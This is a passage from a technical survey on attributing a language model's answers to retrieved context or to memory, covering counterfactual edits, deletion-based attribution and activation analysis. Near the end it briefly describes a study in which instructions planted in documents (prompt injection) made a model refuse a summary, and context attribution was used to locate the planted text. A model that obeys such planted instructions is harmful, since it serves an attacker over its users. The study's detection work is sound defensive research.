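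Such objections appeared in 25.7% of Qwen2.5-14B's records, 0.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's, 0.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's, and none of the three smaller models'. About four fifths of them involved an ordinary year that was wrong only according to the model's knowledge, rather than an impossible date. Even when the edit changed the year by only 2 to 5 years, 7.9% of Qwen2.5-14B's records contained an objection.

The published rates count answers that object to the edited value as coming from the context, because those answers still report it. Leaving them out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. When three people labelled 120 of this model's answers, their labels differed from the software's mostly on these objections, which the labellers tended to attribute to memory.

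It seems wrong to count an answer that objects to the edited passage as memory if the question is whether the context affected the answer. The model would not have written 2029 without that passage. The objection itself comes from memory, so a single label for the whole answer loses information. It would be better to report these answers as a third category.

### When resistance is good judgement

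A model is arguably right to keep its original answer when the context is edited to say something absurd, such as that the iPhone existed in 1967. Longpre and colleagues tested absurd edits, such as replacing a number with a person's name. On questions like those in its training data, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name or place replaced a number or date. They suggest that this resistance could partly protect a system against planted misinformation. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise point out that models should follow new facts in a prompt but resist false ones that an attacker has inserted.

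Whether a model should change its answer to match the context depends on the source. An AI search product reads pages that anyone can publish, so Google's AI Overview should have treated Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship as doubtful. Dana's employer sets its own leave rules, so if its handbook gives her 22 days, the model should answer 22, even if other companies in its training data offer 20.

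A high rate of remembered answers doesn't always mean that a model is worse, because a model with a low rate may accept implausible claims too readily. The rate measures how often the context failed to determine the answer. To keep the model from rejecting an edit as implausible, an evaluator can make small, believable changes and tell the model to answer only from the context. Changing 20 days to 22 works well because the new figure isn't suspicious.

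### Editing the premises

Replacing the answer wherever it appears will never expose a model that copies the figure nearest to Dana's name, because that model also answers 22.

To separate copying from applying the rule, the evaluator has to edit a premise, such as Dana's hire year. With $f(c)$ again standing for the answer that follows from context $c$, this kind of edit produces a context $c'$ such that

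$$f(c') \neq f(c), \quad \text{while } f(c) \text{ still appears in } c'$$

Changing the hire year to 2018 catches both recall and copying, but only the two edits together show which of them happened:

| Answer when recent staff receive 22 days | Answer when Dana's hire year is 2018 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 25 | The model applies the rule |
| 20 | 20 | It recalls a common allowance |
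| 22 | 20 | It copies the nearest figure |
| 20 | 25 | It uses the hire year but recalls the figure for recent staff |

A model that only checks whether the hire year begins with "202" would still pass both tests, so a separate test should change the cutoff year.

Fakepedia's two-step paragraphs also test more than copying, because the model has to combine statements to reach the false answer. When instructed to use only the text, Mistral 7B scored 92% on the direct paragraphs but 60% on the two-step ones, and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% and 10%. A score on direct paragraphs can therefore greatly overstate how well a model reasons from its context.

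In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used a false premise to test commercial models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, along with some open-weight models. They hid two sentences in book text of 10,000 to a million characters. One said that a character was lactose intolerant, and the other described black coffee as a drink made with steamed whole milk. A model that treats both as true should conclude that the character can't drink black coffee. For comparison, the researchers used a true second sentence, such as one about the milk in a cappuccino.

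Average accuracy was 76.2% with the true sentences and 69.2% with the false ones. Accuracy did not fall for Gemini 3 Flash, fell slightly for GPT-5, and fell by about 16 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When answers also had to cite both sentences correctly, the averages fell to 49.9% and 44.0%. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

The drop may have occurred because the models missed the false premise, rather than because they rejected it. A model already knows that a cappuccino contains milk, so it can answer that question without finding the sentence about it, but it needs the sentence for black coffee. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the second sentence only 21.4% of the time even when it was true, so it may often have missed the false one in such long texts.

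The correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model could guess the character's name from a dietary restriction alone, without using the sentence about coffee. It would be more informative to edit a premise so that the correct answer changes from one character to another, as Dana's answer changes from 20 to 25.

Premise edits are harder to automate because someone has to work out what follows from the new text and keep the rest consistent. For example, if a report lists nine injured and five dead, anyone who changes either number must also change the total of fourteen.

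### Conflict is not the normal case

Counterfactual tests use passages that contradict what the model learned in training, but most retrieved passages probably agree with what it learned or cover things it didn't learn. A model could pass every substitution test by using the passage when the passage conflicts with its training, and still answer from memory whenever the two agree.

The results of Abbas and colleagues are compatible with this. Even for claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any documents, it followed the edited passage in 191 of 220 cases. This shows that the passage can override the model's memory, but not whether the model relied on the passage or its memory before the edit.

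The opposite error is also possible. The edit itself may cause the model to answer from memory, as in the earlier Munich example. The share of remembered answers under conflict could therefore be higher or lower than the share in ordinary use.

### Invented people and places

An evaluator can avoid conflict with the model's memory by using documents about things that don't exist. Dana's handbook already works this way, since no model can have learned her hire year. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which stores documents in small add-ons to a model's parameters, combines several such designs. In one, the researchers make two copies of a real passage and give a single fact a different invented value in each. The model should answer differently for each copy, and it can't get either answer from memory. In another, they write passages about invented people, organisations and places, and check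 that the model does no better than chance on the questions without the passages.

A model may fail on invented documents simply because the questions are difficult, so its score on them is hard to interpret on its own. An earlier benchmark compared accuracy on real and invented material but used different questions for each. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) argue that the difference in questions could explain the entire gap in accuracy.

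They therefore matched real documents with invented versions. They started with 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. Then they made ten invented versions of each document by replacing the names, dates and numbers in the document and its questions. Hand-written rules kept totals correct and events in order. A language model drafted the material, but people corrected almost half of the questions and answers, and the work took about 200 hours.

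All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The drop was generally largest for questions that required inference without arithmetic or dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, which fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a 78% increase in its error rate.

On questions whose answers stayed the same in both versions, accuracy fell significantly for only three of the nine models. If the only problem were that unfamiliar names make a text harder to read, accuracy should have fallen on these questions too. So familiarity with the subject probably helped the models answer correctly from the real documents, even though those documents contained the necessary information. This is some of the best evidence that memory contributes when it agrees with the context.

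On reasoning questions about the invented versions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the answer from the original document. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the models weren't simply recalling stored answers instead of reasoning. But the questions also used invented names, so little in them would have prompted a model to recall facts about Apollo. The low rate therefore doesn't rule out direct recall when the names are real.

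A small gap between the two versions can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.4 points overall but got just 76.9% of the questions about invented documents right. A weak model can make similar numbers of mistakes on both versions, so the gap should be read alongside the accuracy.

In a further experiment, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Documents that mixed real and invented details were hardest, probably because the remaining real names led the model to recall facts that the edited text contradicted. A test that uses only completely invented documents would miss these errors. A real company handbook is probably mixed too, since it combines private rules with the names of cities, laws and public holidays that the model already knows.

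## Does removing a passage show where the answer came from?

Deleting a passage is easier than editing a fact, which requires an evaluator to find the fact in the context and write a believable replacement. The evaluator removes the passage from the prompt and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. This works even for explanations that contain no dates or figures to change. Most methods of *context attribution*, which score each part of the context by how much it contributed to a given answer, rely on deletion.

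A large score is good evidence that the answer depended on the passage. A small score is much harder to interpret, because the model may have had the same information from another source.

### Leaving out one passage at a time

The simplest score is the *leave-one-out* score, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define as the drop in the answer's log-probability when a passage is missing. For question $x$, context $c$ and answer $y$, the score of passage $s_i$ is

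$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x, c \setminus s_i)$$

The answer stays fixed throughout. The software doesn't generate a new one, but computes how much probability the model gives to the old one with and without the passage. Suppose a model gives "20" a probability of 0.93 with Dana's full handbook. (All the probabilities here are invented, and the logarithms are natural.)

| Deleted sentence | Probability of "20" without it | Leave-one-out score |
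|---|---|---|
| Staff hired before 2020 receive 25 days | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Staff hired from 2020 on receive 20 days | 0.10 | 2.23 |
| Dana was hired in 2022 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The sentence about 25 days gets a negative score because "20" becomes slightly more likely without it.

Deletion avoids the saturation that kept gradients from showing the importance of Dana's hire year. In the invented model used to explain that problem, the answer's score fell from 4 to 0 if either the leave figure or the hire year was missing, so leave-one-out gives each an importance score of 4. For a model that copies the nearest figure, the hire year's importance score would be 0.

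### ContextCite: deleting at random

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every passage, so a context of 100 sentences takes 101 runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get by with fewer by deleting many sentences at once:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, giving each source a one-in-two chance of staying.
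3. Compute the probability $p$ of the original answer with what is left.
4. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the results from which sources were present.

The formula is linear. If $v_i$ is 1 when source $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, then

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the source's score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a linear formula better than a probability because it has no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

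This works with few runs because most statements depend on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, which averaged about 100 sentences, 95% of statements had at most six relevant sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to identify the two sentences responsible in a 98-sentence context.

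The ContextCite paper evaluated attribution scores in two ways. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sources. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) uses new random deletions. For each deletion, the evaluator adds up the scores of the remaining sources, then checks how closely the ranking of these totals matches the ranking of the answer's actual probabilities. ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and text similarity on both measures, with two small models and three datasets. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

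Both measures are based on deletion, so they can show that a method predicts the effect of deletion, but not that deletion shows where an answer came from.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. An appendix to *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John.

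### Lowering the cost

Liu and colleagues make leave-one-out faster with three shortcuts. The first reuses the model's computations for the text before the deleted passage, which made the method about 1.6 times as fast in practice. The second scores whole paragraphs, then scores sentences only within the highest-scoring paragraphs. The third uses a small model to estimate the scores of a large one from the same family. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter one. Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast.

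Using a smaller model is riskier if the aim is to detect answers that came from memory. A small model has usually memorised fewer facts, so a passage might matter a lot to it and very little to the large model that wrote the answer.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, fade a passage out gradually by reducing the attention it can receive, from full strength at $w_i = 0$ to none at $w_i = 1$. This makes the answer's log-probability a smooth function of the $w_i$. They use its derivatives where every $w_i = 0$ to predict how removing a passage completely would change the log-probability. One backward pass gives the first derivative for every passage. They estimate the higher derivatives by fading all the passages together in random proportions.

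To estimate every leave-one-out value with an error of about $\varepsilon$, the method needs a number of model runs proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the context is. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to the same kind of queries can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee holds only if the higher-order effects shrink quickly enough, a condition they call *stability*. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They scored that passage exactly and estimated the others. The effects shrank as required over the four orders measured, but Liaw and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and note that deleting 12 passages one by one may be faster.

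A faster estimate of leave-one-out still has the same blind spots as leave-one-out.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Leave-one-out measures whether a passage is *necessary*, meaning that the answer becomes less likely without it. A passage is *sufficient* if it makes the answer about as likely as the full context does. For any set of passages $S$:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x, c \setminus S)$$

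$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = \log p(y \mid x, S) - \log p(y \mid x, c)$$

A sufficiency score near zero means $S$ alone does as well as the full context. The rule for recent staff is necessary for Dana's answer but not sufficient, since the model also needs her hire date.

*SelfCite* (2025), a method for training models to cite better, calls these two quantities *probability drop* and *probability hold* and rewards the model for their sum. The term for the full context cancels when they are added, which leaves

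$$\log p(y \mid x, S) - \log p(y \mid x, c \setminus S)$$

The reward compares the cited text with everything the model didn't cite. If the context contains two equally good passages and the model cites one of them, the two terms are about equal and the reward is close to zero, even though the citation is good.

### When two passages contain the same fact

Suppose the company's intranet has a page that repeats all three handbook sentences, and the search system retrieves both. Take a model with no expectations of its own about leave allowances:

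| Documents in the prompt | Probability of "20" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | |
| Handbook only | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Intranet page only | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 2.94 |

The answer depends entirely on having at least one of the two documents, but each has a leave-one-out score of 0.01, so both look irrelevant. Philosophers use the term *overdetermination* for cases like this, where there are two causes and either would have been enough.

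ContextCite handles this case better because its random deletions sometimes remove both documents. Without the sparsity penalty, each document gets a weight of 2.94, half of the 5.89 the handbook would get if it were the only source. With more copies, each one's weight shrinks quickly. If there are five, the other four are all missing in only one of every 16 random deletions, so each copy gets about a sixteenth of the full weight. The ContextCite paper also predicts that its linear formula will become inaccurate when many sources contain the same information, and suggests checking the formula against a few random deletions held out from fitting.

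*Shapley values*, from game theory, divide the credit more evenly. As *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes, they average what a document adds over every order in which the documents could be added to the prompt. Five copies of the same document would each get a fifth of the credit. The exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the documents, or 1,024 results for ten documents, so it is practical only for small numbers of documents. A reader also can't tell from a low Shapley value whether the document was a weak source or one of several good ones.

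Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions from two benchmarks built on long documents with charts and tables. In one, 19.5% of questions had a full copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark lists as evidence. In the other, an unlisted passage or image was enough to establish a required fact for 28% of questions. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The listed evidence is a chart on page 7, but the 92% figure also appears in that page's text and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

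They then covered the evidence with grey boxes, or replaced the text with a placeholder for the text-only model. The table shows how many originally correct answers stayed correct:

| Model | Fact has copies: listed location masked (%) | Fact has copies: every known copy masked (%) | Fact has no known copy: listed location masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
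| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was masked, but not when every copy was masked. Someone who masked only one location would wrongly conclude that these answers didn't depend on the document. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model for facts with copies. The masks also missed some copies, such as values still visible in a figure, so the true effect is probably larger.

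Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with the text-only model. When the fact had copies, the listed location received about a third of the score it got without them, while all the copies together received about as much as a single source normally would. This fits the idea that the score is divided among the copies.

The remedy is to remove every copy together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies, and masking the ones it found closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated copy. Removing all the copies tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but it can't show which copy the model used, since the result would be the same whichever one it was.

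The model's own earlier sentences can also act as a copy of the removed passage. Tang and colleagues address this with recursive tracing, which improved every attribution method they tried it with, including ContextCite.

### Memory works like another copy

A fact learned in training has the same effect as a second passage, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Probability of the answer with the passage | Without it | Score |
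|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is the only source | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Another passage repeats the fact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| The model learned the fact in training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| The passage is irrelevant, and the answer comes from elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

An evaluator can delete the other passage too, but can't delete what the model learned.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what the models knew. They trained three open-weight models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. After training, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the test questions without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context of six segments in random order, three from the training documents and three based on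 documents the models had never been trained on.

They compared four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM searches long contexts by repeatedly splitting them in half, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the context and the answer. The evaluation used four new metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model context attribution score (BCS) | Whether the top segments are necessary and sufficient before the extra training | 0.13–0.70 |
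| Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) | Whether the ranking of the segments stays the same after the training | 0.34–0.56 |
| Attribution preservation score (APS) | BCS and CAC combined, as a harmonic mean | 0.20–0.48 |
| Source separation precision (SSP) | How often the method correctly identifies which segments came from the training documents | About 0.5 |

BCS uses the accuracy of the model's answers instead of their probability. Let $A_{\text{full}}$ and $A_{\text{none}}$ be the accuracy with the full context and with none, $A_{\text{top}}$ the accuracy with only the top segments, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ the accuracy with everything else. Then

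$$\text{BCS} = \sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}} \cdot \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}}$$

The first fraction measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity, and the two can differ widely. For Qwen3-32B, the three segments that TracLLM ranked highest recovered the whole benefit of the context alone, but removing them lost only 44% of it. The other three segments evidently contained much of the same information, which is another case of overdetermination.

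The CAC results show that the rankings changed a lot after training. CAC is 1 for identical rankings and gives the most weight to the top places. Two random rankings of six segments would score about a third, so the lowest scores, 0.34, are hardly better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues count this drop as a failure because they think a segment that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows its content. That confuses whether a segment supports the answer with whether the model depends on it. If training makes a model stop relying on a segment, a method that measures dependence should lower the segment's score. The drop is a problem only for someone who takes a low score to mean the segment is irrelevant.

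SSP tests provenance more directly. Trinh and colleagues turned each method's scores into labels by assuming that if a relevant segment had a low score, its content was already in the model's memory. No method did better than 0.52, and random labels would get 0.5.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test includes only questions that the trained model answers correctly without any context. Since the model doesn't need the segments, deleting one from an unfamiliar document may have as little effect as deleting one from a training document. Even a perfect measure of dependence might not distinguish the two. The test does show that we can't tell from a deletion score whether the model has seen a document before.

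### Ten detectors on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues had something Trinh and colleagues lacked, namely labels based on how a model behaved when the context contradicted it. Their edited passages had already sorted the claims of six models into those from context and those from memory. They could then compare ten ways of detecting the remembered claims, mostly their own versions of published methods. These are the main results, averaged over the six models:

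| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token when the context is removed | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Necessity | 0.59 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |

They also ran the published version of ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random deletions per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, compared with 0.541 for leave-one-out on the same claims.

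The disputed token is the one that carries the edited value, such as the founding year of the Seljuk Empire. One of the two best methods compares the model's *entropy* at that token, a measure of its uncertainty, with and without the context:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Suppose a model gives one year a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03 when the passages are in the prompt, for an entropy of 0.13. If the model has memorised the year, its probabilities without the passages might be 0.90 and 0.10, and the entropy rises only to 0.33. If it hasn't, and spreads its probability evenly over ten years, the entropy rises to 2.30. A small rise therefore suggests that the model had memorised the answer. The other method compares the two distributions directly and does equally well.

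Measuring the whole sentence works less well because only one of its dozen or so tokens carries the disputed value. But in real use, the token to check isn't known in advance. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

They suggest that deletion does poorly because it removes support for a value without forcing the model to choose between two values. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the same value, the model's output changes little, regardless of where the value originally came from.

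### Why entailment fails

Abbas and colleagues argue that a support check can't detect remembered claims because a model that answers from memory cites a source that agrees with its answer. The argument is convincing for ordinary use, where the source and the remembered answer usually agree.

However, their own measurement seems to show a different weakness. In a version of the test that checked each claim against its cited passage, the entailment classifier was given the edited passages. None of the cited passages contained the remembered value, while 96.5% of those cited for claims from the context contained the value claimed. A checker that compared the numbers would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The classifier's AUROC was 0.53, and on average it gave the remembered claims higher entailment scores, 0.33 against 0.21. Three other entailment classifiers, tested on all the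 retrieved passages, did no better. These results suggest that the classifiers fail to detect a wrong year in a passage on the right subject. Fixing that would help only when sources and answers conflict.

### What the model knew and what it used

The best detector mainly measures whether the model could have produced the answer without the passage. Even if it could have, it may still have taken the answer from the passage.

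Qwen2.5-7B usually did so. Only 13.2% of the claims it could produce without documents came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

A crude detector that flagged every claim the model had already learned would catch 29 of the 35 remembered claims and wrongly flag 191 of the other 390, giving an AUROC of 0.67. The entropy method reached 0.78 on all the claims but only 0.65 on those the model had already learned, which include most of the remembered claims.

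The labels may also bias the results towards this kind of detector. A claim counts as remembered if the model did not adopt a false value, which is more likely when the model is confident in the true one. A confidence measure could therefore predict the labels well but be less accurate at identifying the source of an answer when the passage and the model's memory agree.

### When is flagging worthwhile?

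Even a reasonable AUROC can lead to mostly false alarms if remembered claims are rare. Suppose 8.2% of claims come from memory, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, and a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. This is about what an AUROC of 0.78 allows. The precision, or share of flags that are correct, is

$$\frac{0.082 \times 0.60}{0.082 \times 0.60 + 0.918 \times 0.20} \approx 0.21$$

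so about four out of five flags are wrong.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each error. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed claim cost $c$. A flag with precision $P$ saves $cP$ on average and costs $1 - P$, so flagging pays only if

$$P > \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the precision has to exceed 0.5. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, across all models and numbers of flags. They conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on.

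That conclusion depends on the two errors being equally bad, and they probably aren't. As Abbas and colleagues point out, a missed claim misleads the reader about its source, while a false flag only makes the reader check a sound citation. If a miss is three times as bad, the precision needs to exceed only 0.25. Flagging would then reduce the total harm from both errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7% for the other five models, with no reduction for three of them. The largest reduction, 46%, came from the same model with misses counted as five times as bad, but it required flagging 35% of all claims, which is a lot to check for a reader who wanted a quick answer.

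### What deletion does well

Deletion works best when a passage is the only source of a fact, as with private records that the model can't have learned. If removing the sentence with Dana's hire date makes the answer "20" much less likely, the answer depended on that sentence. This drop in likelihood doesn't show how the model used the date, so an evaluator still has to change the date to find out.

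Deletion can also find the passage behind a wrong answer. If the model tells Dana "25" because it applied the rule for earlier staff, a support check shows only that the handbook doesn't back the answer. Deletion would identify the sentence the model misapplied.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite's scores to choose which sources to give Llama-3-8B. The model was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sources instead of the full context. It also answered questions more accurately when they removed the low-scoring sources and asked again, probably because the context contained less distracting text.

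In another test, the researchers planted instructions in documents to change the model's response, an attack known as *prompt injection*. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each. In one apparent miss, the planted text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, New York. The model did refuse, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused when the researchers removed the planted text.

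## Does the model's internal activity show whether it used the context?

Deleting a passage often doesn't show whether the model took a fact from it or recalled the fact from memory. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. They can either change some activations and see whether the answer changes, or train a classifier to predict from the unchanged activations where the answer came from.

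At every layer, the model has a vector for each token, its *hidden state*, and the layer updates this vector twice. Attention adds information from other tokens, and then a *feed-forward network* processes each token's vector separately. If $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the two updates, then

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Earlier experiments linked feed-forward networks to the recall of facts, so many methods assume that attention brings in information from the context and feed-forward networks supply facts learned in training. This division is only approximate. For example, a model would probably need both to apply the handbook's rule to Dana's hire date.

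### Copying activations between runs

*Activation patching* replaces some of the activations in one run of the model with those from another. Suppose an evaluator runs the model on Dana's handbook, then again with a meaningless token in place of "2022". In a third run, the evaluator keeps the damaged prompt but copies in one hidden state from the first run. (These numbers are invented.)

| Run | Probability of "20" |
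|---|---|
| Clean: the original handbook | 0.93 |
| Corrupted: a meaningless token replaces "2022" | 0.45 |
| Restored: the corrupted prompt, with one hidden state from the clean run | 0.81 |

The effect of that hidden state is the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.81 - 0.45}{0.93 - 0.45} = 0.75$$

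Repeating this for other tokens and layers shows where information about the hire year affects the answer. This kind of analysis is called *causal mediation* analysis because it is used to find the parts of a model that carry, or mediate, the effect of an input on the output.

A large effect is strong evidence that the model used the information in the hidden state. A small effect is ambiguous, as with deletion, because the model may answer from memory when an evaluator blocks the computation it normally uses. Patching also combines activations that might never occur together in normal use, so the model may behave unusually in a patched run.

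### Inside the Fakepedia answers

Monea and colleagues applied causal mediation to GPT2-XL, from 2019, and Llama 2 7B as the models answered questions about Fakepedia's false paragraphs, such as the one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They counted an answer as grounded if it matched the paragraph.

The researchers corrupted a run by replacing the subject of the question, here "Eiffel Tower", with a special token that has no text. An earlier version of the method added random noise, but they found its results depended heavily on the type and amount of noise. They then restored one token position at a time, across all layers at once. Restoring all layers together made the analysis 32 to 48 times as fast, but it can't show which layer matters.

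The model's internal activity differed clearly between grounded and ungrounded answers. In ungrounded answers, the feed-forward networks had a large effect at the last token of the subject, where earlier studies had found that models retrieve facts. In grounded answers, no single component stood out. Monea and colleagues conclude that using the context is a more distributed process than recalling a fact.

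They then trained a classifier to recognise the two patterns in 4,000 answers from GPT2-XL, half of them grounded. Its inputs were 18 effects, covering three kinds of activation at six groups of token positions. It classified 92.8% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 76.3% for a version given only the answer's probability in the clean and corrupted runs.

But we can tell these answers apart by comparing them with the paragraph, so they don't require a detector. A detector would be useful when the paragraph and the model's memory agree, but the experiment did not test that case. The corruption also removes the subject's name rather than the paragraph's false claim, so it shows where the model processes the subject. The evidence linking this processing to memory comes partly from those earlier studies.

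### ReDeEP: one score for context, one for memory

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, designed two scores that don't require corrupted runs.

The *external context score* measures whether an attention head's information from the context reaches the output. For each token of the answer, the software takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from the head and averages their final hidden states into a vector $e$. The score is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the final hidden state $h$ of the answer token:

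$$E = \frac{e \cdot h}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. The software converts the hidden states before and after the network into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped at each point. It then compares the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence.

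In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in responses without errors than in responses with them. Feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher knowledge scores in responses with errors. ReDeEP therefore adds up the knowledge scores $P$ of selected networks and subtracts the context scores of selected heads:

$$\text{hallucination score} = \alpha \sum P - \beta \sum E$$

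Its AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.75 and 0.82 for three Llama models, 0.02 to 0.04 better than the best alternative for each.

Sun and colleagues also altered these components, randomising the attention of 32 heads that tend to copy text and multiplying the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes made error-free responses less likely, and had a larger effect than the same changes to neighbouring components. This shows that the components matter, but a tenfold increase is too drastic to show much about whether their normal activity causes errors. A gentler intervention, in which the researchers moderately strengthened the heads and weakened the networks while the model wrote, is more convincing. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses somewhat more truthful.

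In 77.5% of the cases with errors, the model had attended to the right part of the document, according to GPT-4o. The model apparently lost the information later, so an attention map would not have shown a problem.

Despite its name, the parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction, whether or not the change comes from stored knowledge. If a late feed-forward network changes the prediction for Dana from "25" to "20", the score will be high whether the network recalled a common allowance or worked out that 2022 comes after 2020. RAGTruth's labels can't be used to tell these cases apart, because its annotators judged only whether the source supported each response.

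### FACTUM: more memory in correct citations

ReDeEP's results suggest that errors occur when memory contributes too much. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found something close to the opposite for citations. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, with a source number after each sentence. They then examined the activations at the number itself, for example the "1" in "[Source: 1]", using four scores:

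| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | Cosine similarity between the number's final hidden state and an attention-weighted average of the documents' hidden states |
| Attention sink use | Share of attention that goes to the first token of the prompt |
| Parametric force | Length of the feed-forward update, $\lVert m \rVert$ |
| Pathway alignment | Cosine similarity between the attention update $a$ and the feed-forward update $m$ |

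The second score relies on a theory that models use the first token to help combine information in long prompts. The fourth score is near 1 when the two updates point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

A larger language model judged whether each cited document supported the sentence that cited it. Correct citations had higher parametric force than incorrect ones in both models, and they also had more attention to the first token. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the model's memory confirming the content of the documents.

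If that is right, a strong contribution from memory is not evidence that an answer is ungrounded. But the two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because ReDeEP measures changes in the prediction, averaged over all the tokens of a response, while FACTUM measures the size of an update at a single token.

Calling this update memory is also a problem, because the model can't have learned in training which document would be number 1 in this particular prompt. The update at that token therefore can't simply be a recalled fact. It might reflect confidence, or the process of matching the sentence to a source. The model can also write a sentence from memory and then cite the correct document, so strong recall and a correct citation can occur together even though the document had no influence on the sentence.

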